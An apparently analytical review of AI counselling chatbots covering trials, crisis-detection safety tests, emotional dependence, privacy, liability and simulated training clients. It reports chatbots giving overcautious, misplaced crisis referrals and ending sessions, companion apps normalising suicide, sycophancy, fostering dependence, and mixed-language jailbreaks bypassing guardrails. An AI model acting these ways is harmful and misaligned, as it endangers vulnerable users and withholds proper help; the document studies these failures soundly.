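The first counselling bots to reach a wide public were scripted. Woebot, the best known, led users through CBT exercises with messages that people had written in advance. In 2017, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile assigned 70 young adults to either two weeks with Woebot or an e-book about depression, and depression fell more in the Woebot group. Woebot's maker closed the app in June 2025.

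Scripted programs are predictable, but they handle mixed problems badly. Jacobson gives the example of someone who drinks at parties to ease social anxiety. A scripted program has to treat the drinking and the anxiety one after the other, even though they are intertwined. Some products were only partly scripted. Gratzer describes Tess as a hybrid with thousands of replies and exercises prepared in advance, and Wysa as AI combined with exercises its team had approved.

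Purpose-built generative bots are now in use, though it is hard to say how widely. One Mind's *Limbic* (2026), a promotional profile, reports that health systems and insurers in the UK and US use Limbic's AI and that it has supported more than 600,000 patients. That total probably includes many people who only answered questions from the company's referral tool, Limbic Access. Therabot remains closer to research. In August, VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) still described its title question as one that Therabot's developer hoped to answer.

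Many people who want emotional support from an AI use a general-purpose chatbot. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) surveyed 354 people who had used generative AI for this purpose. Of these, 74.3% had used ChatGPT, 19.5% Google's Gemini and 7.9% Microsoft's Copilot, with some using several. Chatbots don't only attract people who have never been able to see a professional, since 61% of respondents had received mental health care at some point and nearly a fifth were receiving it at the time.

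### Therabot against a waiting list

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, reported the first clinical trial of a generative therapy bot, Therabot. They recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one. They gave 106 participants access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted the first group daily to use the bot for four weeks, then left it available without prompts for another four.

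The Therabot group's average score on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire fell by 6.1 points in four weeks, while the waiting group's fell by 2.6. By eight weeks, the scores had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. The effect size for anxiety was 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight, which is large by the usual convention. For weight concerns, it was 0.82 and 0.63.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms. That is a before-and-after figure, so it includes natural recovery. By the eighth week, people on the waiting list had improved more than half as much as people with the bot. The gap between the groups is the fair measure of Therabot's effect, and it was still worthwhile, at about 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight.

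As in any waiting-list trial, some of the difference between the groups may come from attention and hope. Therabot's users got a daily prompt and, on average, about six hours of conversation. The waiting group got neither, and everybody knew which group they were in. The trial shows that Therabot works better than waiting, but not whether a good workbook or an ordinary chatbot would have done as well. Jacobson compared the results to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy, but the trial had no group treated by therapists. Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist, though people can feel close to something that isn't helping them. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active control group.

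Trained staff also monitored Therabot, reading its replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. These 28 interventions are very few given that each user sent an average of 260 messages, but they come to about one for every four of the 106 users. If its clients resembled these volunteers, a clinic offering such a bot to 10,000 people would need staff to make about 2,600 interventions in two months.

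The symptom scores therefore apply to a bot backed by a human team. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial, said in 2025 that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". Models have improved a great deal since then, but nobody has repeated the trial without the staff.

### Comparisons with something better than nothing

To be worth building, a purpose-built bot should do better than a chatbot anyone can already download. Kuta (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* with ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused brief therapy. In this approach, the client describes the problem and what she hopes for, and the conversation then turns to finding a small step she could take.

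The trial had 147 English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. One group was asked to complete nine ChatMind sessions over three weeks. Another was asked to talk to ChatGPT nine times about whatever was bothering them, and a third did neither. On the PHQ-9 depression scale, the ChatMind group improved by 2.7 points more than the third group (d = 0.47) and the ChatGPT group by 2.5 points more (d = 0.44). Neither difference reached the 3.3 points that Kuta takes as the smallest change that matters to a patient. Neither chatbot had a statistically significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

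The two chatbots differed by only 0.2 points, but the trial was too small to show that they are equally good. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, ran from ChatMind being 2.6 points better to ChatGPT being 2.2 points better. A difference at either end of that range would be nearly as large as the effect of having a chatbot at all.

Other features of the trial make its result even less certain. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, perhaps because ChatMind required a promotional code. The paper is also inconsistent about how many participants never filled in the final questionnaire. Its text implies 37%, but a table puts dropout at 52% overall and 66% for ChatMind. Kuta had worked for the company that owns ChatMind and helped develop the app, although researchers without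 ties to the company did the analysis. Her conflict of interest would favour ChatMind, so it makes the finding of no difference somewhat more believable.

*GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of conversation from the effect of clinical design. The study randomly assigned 45 Chinese university students to one of three versions of a mindfulness course based on dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which teaches skills for handling strong emotions. The first was a website with text and videos. The second added a general chatbot. The third gave the chatbot DBT instructions, a library of DBT material and practice scenarios based on the student's own life. Comparing the second version with the first tests whether conversation helps, and comparing the third with the second tests whether the clinical design helps.

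After 30 days, the main questionnaires showed neither. Scores for difficulty in regulating emotions fell by 6 to 9 points in all three groups, with no sign that any group had improved more than the others. With about 14 students in each group, only a very large difference would have shown up.

The full version seemed to hold students' attention. They met the target of four practice sessions in 71% of weeks, compared with 53% for the website and 42% for the plain chatbot. The tone of their writing also became more positive between the first and last message of a session, by 4.3 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.6 for the plain chatbot. But when students reported their own mood before and after practice, the groups did not differ significantly. This is probably because students begin a structured exercise by writing about what is wrong and end it by writing about what they have learned,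 so their language becomes more positive whether or not their mood improves. Ye and colleagues treat the tone score as a measure of language only.

In a larger comparison of this type, Limbic randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to its therapy app or to a PDF workbook containing the same exercises. Over six weeks, people spent an average of 61 minutes in the app and 16 minutes with the workbook. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 3.0 points in the app group and 2.8 points in the workbook group, and anxiety improved at the same rate in both. Anxiety improved more among users who chose the app's guided sessions more often, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

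Developers often point out, correctly, that people abandon mental health apps within days; Hepburn cites research in which only 4% were still using one after 15 days. A bot that keeps people talking seems to solve this problem, but two trials cast doubt on the idea that engagement is the main obstacle. In Limbic's trial, nearly four times as much use brought no more relief on average, and in the student trial, the group that practised most did no better on the questionnaires.

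Longer studies have not been more encouraging. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression over a year. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) also reports a negative result. Access to a chatbot is a weaker treatment than nine scheduled sessions, though it is closer to what a health service would provide. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reviews the wider evidence and describes modest relief of depression in trials too weak to establish that the technology itself was responsible.

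### Limbic against human therapists

In March 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Limbic that tested the "Limbic Layer", software that adds clinical reasoning to an ordinary language model (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026, *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*). The researchers randomly assigned 227 people to a live text session with a plain model (a version of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same model plus the layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. Then 22 clinicians, who did not know which transcripts came from whom, rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of how competently someone delivers CBT.

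Models with the layer scored 43% higher than plain models and also outscored the human therapists. The company reported that 74.3% of the AI sessions did better than the top tenth of human sessions. Participants rated the AI and the humans about equally.

The comparison with plain models is the more informative part. Like Kuta's test, it measures what clinical design adds, which here was a great deal. All four models improved, so the effect isn't specific to one of them. The result also fits the evidence from *Mind Companion* that a model can match therapists on the words it produces.

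The comparison with humans needs more caution. Emora Health's *AI outperformed therapists*, a commentary from a children's mental health clinic, points out that the study covered only adults and only CBT by text. It also puts the number of human therapists at six, a small sample of the profession. Any who normally worked face to face would have been at a disadvantage when typing. The scale measures how well a session is run. It doesn't measure whether the client is less depressed a month later, and in Limbic's own workbook trial the app had no advantage on that outcome.

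Rollwage and colleagues also looked at outcomes outside the experiment, using 19,674 conversations with 8,920 users of Limbic's app. Of the users with the most exposure to the layer, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. But the layer is more active during structured sessions, so high exposure partly reflects a person's choice to do structured therapeutic work, and people who choose that may be more likely to recover with any form of help. Some of these users were also seeing an NHS therapist.

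Limbic sells the system it tested. Ross Harper, one of the study's nine authors, co-founded the company and is its chief executive. Rollwage and Jessica McFadyen have declared that they are employees with shares, and Tobias Hauser has declared that he is a paid consultant with shares. Blind rating helps protect against bias in the scores, but not against choosing a test that suits the product. City AM's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, which is Limbic's press release, makes a much stronger claim of superiority to clinicians than a rating of single sessions can support.

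### The argument from unmet need

One argument for letting bots work alone is that few people get help from anyone. Kuta cites estimates that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8% in poorer ones, receive even minimally adequate treatment. Waits for mental health services average more than three months. Jacobson estimates that there are 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider. No plausible training programme will close a gap that large, and each additional conversation with a bot costs very little.

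Some people also avoid counsellors for reasons that more counsellors would not fix. The American Psychoanalytic Association's *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?* lists privacy and freedom from stigma among the attractions of software. Kuta cites an experiment in which people who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged and more willing to express sadness. Bots can also reply at any hour. Therabot's users wrote more at times when people tend to feel unwell, including the middle of the night, when few counsellors are available.

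These are strong reasons to want something that works without a professional, but weaker reasons for it to be a bot. If a workbook relieves symptoms as well as an app does, it meets the same need, costs less and carries no risk of unexpected replies. A bot's advantage would then depend on people who would talk to a machine at 3 a.m. but never open a workbook. There are probably many of them, but trials that recruit people willing to accept either are poorly suited to counting them.

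A more serious problem is that relief among volunteers does not show that the bots are safe for everyone who uses them. Ye and colleagues excluded students with a PHQ-9 score above 14 and anyone who reported even occasional thoughts of death or self-harm. Kuta excluded people in psychiatric treatment. These exclusions were responsible, but no researcher screens the users of a public app, and the people the trials excluded are among those most likely to need help at night.

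The trials are also too small to detect rare harms. If none of the *n* people in a study is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Kuta reported no adverse events among the 104 people assigned to a chatbot, so the true rate could still be nearly 3%, or about 2,900 people in a service with 100,000 users. It could be higher if some harms went unreported, and people who have a bad experience may be the ones who stop answering questionnaires.

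Defenders of bots can reply that demanding perfect safety is itself harmful if it leaves people with no help. They can also point out that many people without a purpose-built bot will use ChatGPT instead. This seems to me the best argument for purpose-built bots, and it means they should be compared with general chatbots. On the present evidence, they relieve symptoms about as well as a general chatbot, so the main reason to prefer one would be that it harms fewer people.

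No trial has been large enough to test that. Researchers would need about 3,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one user in 1,000. That is nearly 30 times as many as received Therabot. They would need tens of thousands to show that one bot causes half as much of that harm as another.

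## Autonomous counsellor bots: crises, dependence and responsibility

Clinical trials of counselling bots are too small to measure rare harms, so researchers mostly study safety by simulating crises or auditing real conversations. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. According to *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, ChatGPT handles several times as many conversations about suicide as the main US crisis line.

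### From a warning sign to a call for help

When a client in crisis talks to a bot, she has to show some sign of danger, the software has to detect it, the bot has to reply well, and someone has to get her help. Any of these steps can fail even if the others work.

Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the American company Slingshot AI, has two systems for detecting risk, which Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Simulations*. The model that talks to the client is meant to detect risk itself and offer a crisis line. Separately, a fast classifier flags any message that might indicate suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a slower language model checks the flagged messages for false alarms. If it confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the bot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

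Clients often don't state the danger in words that a classifier recognises. One Ash user had a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier missed the danger, but the conversational model decoded the message and gave crisis resources.

Risk can also build up without any single alarming message. A client might mention that she isn't sleeping, say ten messages later that she has found a new home for her dog, and then say that she feels calm at last. A detector that scores each message separately might not flag any of them. Areias, Botelho and colleagues therefore built a classifier that reads the whole conversation so far (*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, 2026). It typically flagged risk at the same turn as the psychologists who checked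 it, though its average delay was about two turns.

Cultural differences make distress even harder to detect. Developers train most systems on Western data, as Steigerwald and colleagues point out, and people from other cultures may express distress less directly. A widow who writes that she will be with her husband soon may be expressing her faith or announcing a plan. A client who shows distress by falling silent gives the software no text to score. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which attempts to bypass models' safety guardrails succeeded 9% of the time in English and 69% of the time when the text mixed languages. Those were deliberate attacks, not messages from clients in distress, but the results suggest that protections tested in English may fail someone who switches between languages.

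Once a bot has recognised a crisis, it usually recommends outside help, and the client may refuse. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every chatbot recommended help, nearly always in its first reply, but they differed widely in how long they continued after refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. In all five product lines with two versions in the test, the newer version stopped sooner.

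A chatbot that stops urging outside help sooner isn't necessarily worse. The Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe, while Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its advice but almost never asked about safety after the change of subject. The chatbots' more obvious failing was that they rarely asked why the user was refusing. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what stood in the way.

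In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues of 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support, one woman feared that if a hospital admitted her, nobody would look after her husband, who has Alzheimer's. Repeating a crisis line's number does nothing about that, but a counsellor who knew about her fear could help her arrange care for him.

Ash's banner and Therabot's emergency button both leave it to the client to call for help. In the survey, 89% of participants had received at least one suggestion of professional or crisis support from a chatbot, but Varadarajan and colleagues found no link between such suggestions and contacting a professional. They did find a link between suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer and contacting a trusted person. This may partly be because people who have someone to turn to are more likely to get that suggestion.

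Respecting the client's autonomy is also difficult in a crisis. Steigerwald's group says clients should be able to reach a human immediately on request, but the people at greatest risk may be the least likely to ask. Participants in the survey ranked six replies to a statement of suicidal intent. Those with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly favoured crisis resources or a transfer to a human, but those with two or more risk markers had almost no preference between these and continued conversation. A bot that followed its clients' wishes would therefore offer crisis resources or a transfer less readily to the people who most needed them.

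### Why most alarms are false

An obvious remedy is to have the software alert a human whenever it detects danger. Whether this works depends on how rare danger is. Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations, 1% of which involve a client at acute risk. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the risky conversations, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it leaves 95% of the others unflagged.

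There are then 100 risky conversations, of which the detector flags 90 and misses 10. There are 9,900 others, and it wrongly flags 5% of them, or 495. So:

share of alarms that are real = 90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

About six alarms in seven are false, although the detector is right about 95% of the time. The share of false alarms rises as acute risk becomes rarer. If only 0.15% of conversations involved acute risk, fewer than 3% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

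What these errors cost depends on who is reading.

| Outcome | Nobody reads | Staff read only flagged conversations | A counsellor reads every message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 true alarms | The client sees a crisis number and decides alone whether to use it | Staff can contact the client, if they are on duty and have her details | The counsellor can ask about suicide in her next message |
| 495 false alarms | The client gets an unnecessary warning | Staff read a private conversation for nothing | The counsellor dismisses the alert in seconds |
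| 10 misses | The conversation carries on as if nothing were wrong | Nobody looks, so the conversation carries on | The counsellor may notice the danger herself |

On-call staff who read only flagged conversations cannot help the ten people the detector missed. Reading 585 flagged conversations at ten minutes each would also take them about 98 hours. Stamatis and colleagues had to raise the threshold for their audit of Ash because the first one produced more false alarms than their clinicians could keep up with.

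A second check, like Ash's, reduces the workload but also discards some true alarms. Suppose it discards 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the true ones. That leaves 99 false alarms and 81 true ones, so 45% of the alarms are now true, but the number of misses rises from 10 to 19.

Average sensitivity can also hide unfairness between groups. Suppose that 80 of the 100 clients at risk speak directly and the detector catches 95% of them, while the other 20 speak indirectly and it catches 70%. Overall sensitivity is still 90%, but the detector misses 4 of the 80 and 6 of the 20, so a client in the smaller group is six times as likely to go unnoticed.

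The base rate also affects how to interpret developers' figures. Areias and colleagues, most of whom work for the digital health company Sword Health, report a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85%. About three-quarters of their test conversations contained risk, so most of the alarms were real. If only 1% of conversations contained risk, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 6% of alarms would be real.

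### What safety tests have found

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore et al., 2025), an influential early test, found serious failings in the models of its time. In one experiment, the researchers described fictional people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary troubles, and asked each model questions such as whether it would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time, and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75%. The models generally showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. These survey answers may not predict how a model would treat a client with schizophrenia.

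The other experiment tested replies to signs of suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one message, the user had just lost a job and asked about bridges of great height. GPT-4o expressed sympathy and then named some tall bridges. The models replied inappropriately at least 20% of the time on average, and commercial therapy bots did so about half the time. Sixteen human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time.

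Newer models recognise an open crisis much more reliably. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in 125 configurations on 200 simulated clients. The conversations lasted up to 20 turns and involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no risk. The average score for clinical judgement was 99.8 out of 100. The average for exploring risk (finding out what a client intends, what has happened and what protects them) was 79.9, and individual configurations ranged from 22 to 93. The weaker models can express concern and recommend help but don't find out much about the danger.

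Tests with simulated teenagers gave more worrying results. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Clinicians wrote the scenarios, and the researchers varied how the teenager behaved within each one. They also ran every scenario with and without a prompt that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first.

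The prompt reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but the rate of failure to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. A developer can usually stop a chatbot from role-playing a romance by telling it not to, but telling it to be careful doesn't help if it fails to detect the danger.

When a teenager pushed back against a refusal, chatbots without the prompt became 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to offer a mental health diagnosis, give medication advice or help with substance misuse. Mock and colleagues examined the written reasoning that some chatbots produce before they reply. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning identified no risk, 58% when it identified a risk but did not plan everything the situation required, and 14% when it planned every required step. In one case, Grok 4.7's reasoning stated that a teenager was still thinking about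 self-harm, but the chatbot chose not to ask about it.

These failure rates look far worse than the K-Bench scores partly because the scoring is stricter. A chatbot failed a SAFE-Teen criterion if it failed in any version of the scenario, while K-Bench averages many items. Both benchmarks use language models to play the client and grade the replies, and no teenagers checked whether the simulated teenagers were realistic. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing chatbots than for predicting how often a real teenager would get a bad answer.

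The product built around a model also affects safety. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested public apps in 960 conversations of 20 turns each, with simulated users from Singapore who were thinking about or planning suicide. Companion apps, including a "Therapist" character on Character.AI, averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4 and GPT-5.5 2.1, but Grok 4.3 averaged 12. When the simulated user moved from thoughts to plans, the companion apps more often made suicide seem normal or attractive, or encouraged the next step.

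### An audit of real conversations

In the largest study of real users, the audit of Ash, Stamatis and colleagues used a language model to search 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025 for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It flagged 800. Ash's own classifier had already caught 456 of these, and psychologists reviewed the rest, confirming 80 cases that the classifier had missed. The conversational model had still offered crisis resources in 77 of those cases, and the other three all involved self-harm.

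This is good evidence for having two independent systems. Even if all 456 of the classifier's detections were genuine, it caught at most 85% of the cases the audit found, and the conversational model caught nearly all of the rest.

The researchers report a failure rate of 0.38% (3 out of 800), which looks better than it should because it is based on all the flagged conversations, many of which contained no risk. Of the 80 genuine cases that got past the classifier, 3.75% received no crisis resources.

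To look for cases the audit might have missed, clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations. They found six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The auditing model flagged 11 of the 600, including those six, so just over half of its alarms were real. This is much better than the 15% in the illustration, mainly because the model's specificity was over 99%. But with only six cases, a perfect record is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 46%.

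The audit covered only users who had agreed to share their data for research, and four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI. The audit also counted a conversation as handled if the client received crisis resources, but the work on refusals shows that a client can receive a phone number and still be in danger.

Some of the failures in these tests can be fixed without a new model. Areias and colleagues added their classifier, a verification step and a written safety protocol to two existing models. Five psychologists then rated the models' replies to simulated clients without knowing which version had produced them. The estimated probability of a proper response to risk rose from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model. With these additions, about one response in eight was still inadequate or excessive.

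### When caution does harm

Suhas and colleagues argue that a bot can damage treatment if it mentions a crisis line whenever it is in doubt. They tested four models on 250 moments from simulated prolonged exposure therapy, in which a client with post-traumatic stress disorder deliberately relives a memory until it becomes less upsetting. The therapist needs to keep the client's attention on the memory, even though this is distressing.

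Three of the models often did the opposite. They told the client to breathe, feel her feet on the floor and remember that she was safe, which in this therapy helps her avoid the memory. In a simulated session about a car crash, one model suggested emergency services or a crisis line. In another session, about a past hostage-taking, the same model told the client to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene. The researchers counted 274 cases of misplaced crisis resources, only two of them from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

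The paper attributes the problem to safety training, but it compares four different models rather than testing any model before and after such training. Claude Sonnet 4.6's result suggests that a safety-trained model can learn to tell a memory from an emergency. The language models that scored the replies often disagreed about whether a reply was therapeutically appropriate. Only six of the 250 moments involved imminent risk, so the steep fall in scores at that level is weak evidence.

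When no human is present, the cautious, calming replies may be the responsible choice, even though they spoil the exercise. A therapist who lets a client's distress rise can see how she is coping and stay with her until it passes, but a bot can do neither. It might be better not to offer this kind of therapy through an unsupervised bot at all.

Companies may also exercise caution by having the bot end the conversation. Steigerwald and colleagues report that Tess ends the session when a user expresses suicidal intent, and that the safety measures of Replika, a companion app, can abruptly cut off sensitive conversations. This protects the company from saying the wrong thing, but leaves the user alone just after she has disclosed that she is in danger.

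### Emotional dependence

A client's dependence on a bot is harmful if the bot displaces other people in her life or she finds it hard to stop using it. Clients can become dependent on human counsellors too, but counselling with a person usually works towards an ending. A bot is available at any hour for as long as the client keeps the app.

For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diaries, chat transcripts and interviews from 24 people who often used AI for emotional support. All of them valued its convenience. The AI's personalised and positive language helped them trust it, but also seemed to make it harder to remember that they were talking to a machine. A study of such a small group of willing users can show how trust develops, but not how often it becomes harmful.

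Volpato and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment in which people who used ChatGPT more than the study required reported less socialising and greater emotional dependence. These participants chose the extra use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 22% of participants scored at or above the midpoint of a scale of reliance on AI. People who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported more reliance and more harmful experiences than other participants, but about the same benefits. Most participants (71%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person.

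Over half the participants had seen a chatbot normalise harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to others or reinforce an unfounded belief. Yet 75% found their conversations helpful often or very often, and only 3% found them harmful that often. Exposure to harmful chatbot behaviour was unrelated to how much people used AI. Reliance was higher among people whose chatbot acted like a therapist, promised confidentiality or encouraged them to keep talking. These are only correlations, but they suggest that limiting hours of use would be a poor safeguard and changing what the bot does would be a better one.

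Developers can change this behaviour. In the tests with simulated teenagers, the added prompt cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, although many replies improved only from bad to partly adequate. Nepal's group found that the chatbots that stopped recommending outside help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Both studies measured chatbots' behaviour, and nobody has yet shown that changing it makes real clients less dependent.

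### Confiding in a company

People who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts usually give that information to a company under its terms of service, without the protection of a counsellor's professional duty of confidentiality. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls* notes that many users believe HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers their chatbot conversations, although it does not apply to most of these platforms. Companies may use the conversations to train models unless the user opts out, and models can memorise parts of their training data.

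The researchers also examined 87 chatbot apps and asked the people they surveyed how various privacy controls would affect their willingness to confide. Being able to delete conversations or accounts had the greatest effect, though many users doubted that deletion would remove everything. Users had trouble understanding technically stronger protections, such as processing messages only on their own device. Requiring a second proof of identity at login made people feel safer but less willing to use the chatbot, because it got in the way when they were upset.

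Privacy also conflicts with crisis detection. Software has to read clients' messages to detect danger, and a person has to see the conversation to check an alarm. In the illustration above, staff who reviewed every alarm would read the private disclosures of 495 people who were not at acute risk. A service that does this can't promise complete confidentiality, but it can justify the review if it tells clients beforehand who may read their messages and why, and limits reviewers to what they need.

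### Who answers for a missed crisis

If a counsellor ignores a clear warning, her client or the client's family can complain to her employer or professional body and may be able to sue. Steigerwald and colleagues point out that the usual rules of liability assume a human made the decision. With a bot, one company may have trained the model, another may have written the prompt and set the alarm threshold, and a clinic may have recommended the app, so each can blame the others. Although nobody decided to ignore that particular client, whoever set the threshold decided how many missed warnings to accept, and their organisation is a reasonable place to put responsibility.

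American courts are starting to deal with these questions. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that the claims include wrongful death and assisted suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. In January 2026, Character.AI settled the first wave of lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides.

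In June 2026, a coalition of 42 states demanded records on OpenAI's advertising and on how it keeps users engaged, handles health data and treats minors, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The states also asked about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law, in *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026), that it took the concerns seriously and was cooperating.

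Kentucky has also sued over AI chatbots. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* presents the case as a model for other states and notes that the law firm representing Kentucky played a leading role in litigation over opioids and social media addiction.

Subpoenas and settlements don't establish what standard of care applies when a bot counsels a suicidal client. ChatGPT is also a general-purpose product, and a company that sells a bot specifically for counselling would find it harder to argue that it never meant to offer therapy.

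### Oversight that could make bots acceptable

The trials mostly support use by adults with mild or moderate symptoms, so a cautious service would start by limiting its bot to them. A questionnaire at sign-up will not enforce the limit, because people can hide that they are suicidal or become suicidal later. In Varadarajan's survey, 21% of participants were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional about their problems. Clients will be more honest if disclosure leads to a conversation with a person than if it locks them out.

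The service should also test its whole escalation process before release, with simulated clients who hint at danger, mix languages and refuse help. It should repeat the tests whenever the model changes, since the newer chatbots in Nepal's study gave up sooner than the ones they replaced. Vowels's group keeps its test material secret so that developers can't train their models to pass. The tests should cover staff as well as software. If an alarm at 3 a.m. is supposed to reach a counsellor, someone should set one off at that hour and check that a counsellor responds.

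A service needs enough staff to review all the alarms it expects, including false ones. Staff in Therabot's trial read the bot's replies and stepped in, so a service that cites the trial's results should provide similar supervision or show that its bot is safe without it. If a service has enough staff to read only a small fraction of its alarms, it should serve fewer clients or choose people at lower risk.

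Finally, operators should report serious incidents to an independent body, along with the number of conversations they handled, so that others can calculate the incident rate. They also need clinicians to read a random sample of conversations that raised no alarm, because an operator that reviews only its alarms will not find the people its detector missed. In the illustration, there is one such person in every 1,000 conversations, so a small service could read hundreds of transcripts without finding any. It would have to pool its findings with other services to learn how often its kind of bot fails.

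## Simulated clients for training counsellors

The value of a simulated client depends on whether practising with it makes trainees better counsellors. Steigerwald and colleagues point out that studies have more often measured how well the simulator performs than how well trainees later do with real people.

Trainee counsellors usually practise with another student playing the client, so both have to be free at the same time and somebody has to supervise. This is especially hard to arrange on distance courses. *Learning Through Simulation* (Akkurt, Maurya and Brown, 2025) describes an online counselling programme whose students can practise live only in an online skills class and a five-day residency. A language model can play the client whenever the student is free, and the session leaves a transcript that a teacher can discuss with her.

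### Persona, rules and feedback

The simplest way to make a simulated client is to write a short prompt. Akkurt and colleagues gave students a paragraph to paste into ChatGPT, asking it to play Omar, a 22-year-old who is the first in his family to go to college. Omar has racing thoughts, sleeps badly and doubts that he belongs there. ChatGPT had to make up everything else about him.

VirCo (Virtual Client) gives the model a more detailed client description. It comes from the Nuremberg group that also proposed the division into three uses. *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht, 2026) describes seven personas that experts wrote for German-speaking students. One of them, Lina, used to smoke about seven joints a day and has been clean for a week. She is irritable and has stomach trouble, her husband still smokes and sees no need to stop, and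 other counselling centres haven't helped. She can imagine leaving him, but the thought scares her. A trainee can ask about the withdrawal, the marriage or the earlier counselling and get consistent answers.

Patient-Ψ's prompt contains a cognitive model from CBT, which sets out the client's core beliefs (for example, that she is unlovable), the assumptions that follow from them and her ways of coping. The trainee interviews the simulated client and tries to reconstruct this model. The exercise teaches case conceptualisation, which means explaining why a client thinks and acts as she does.

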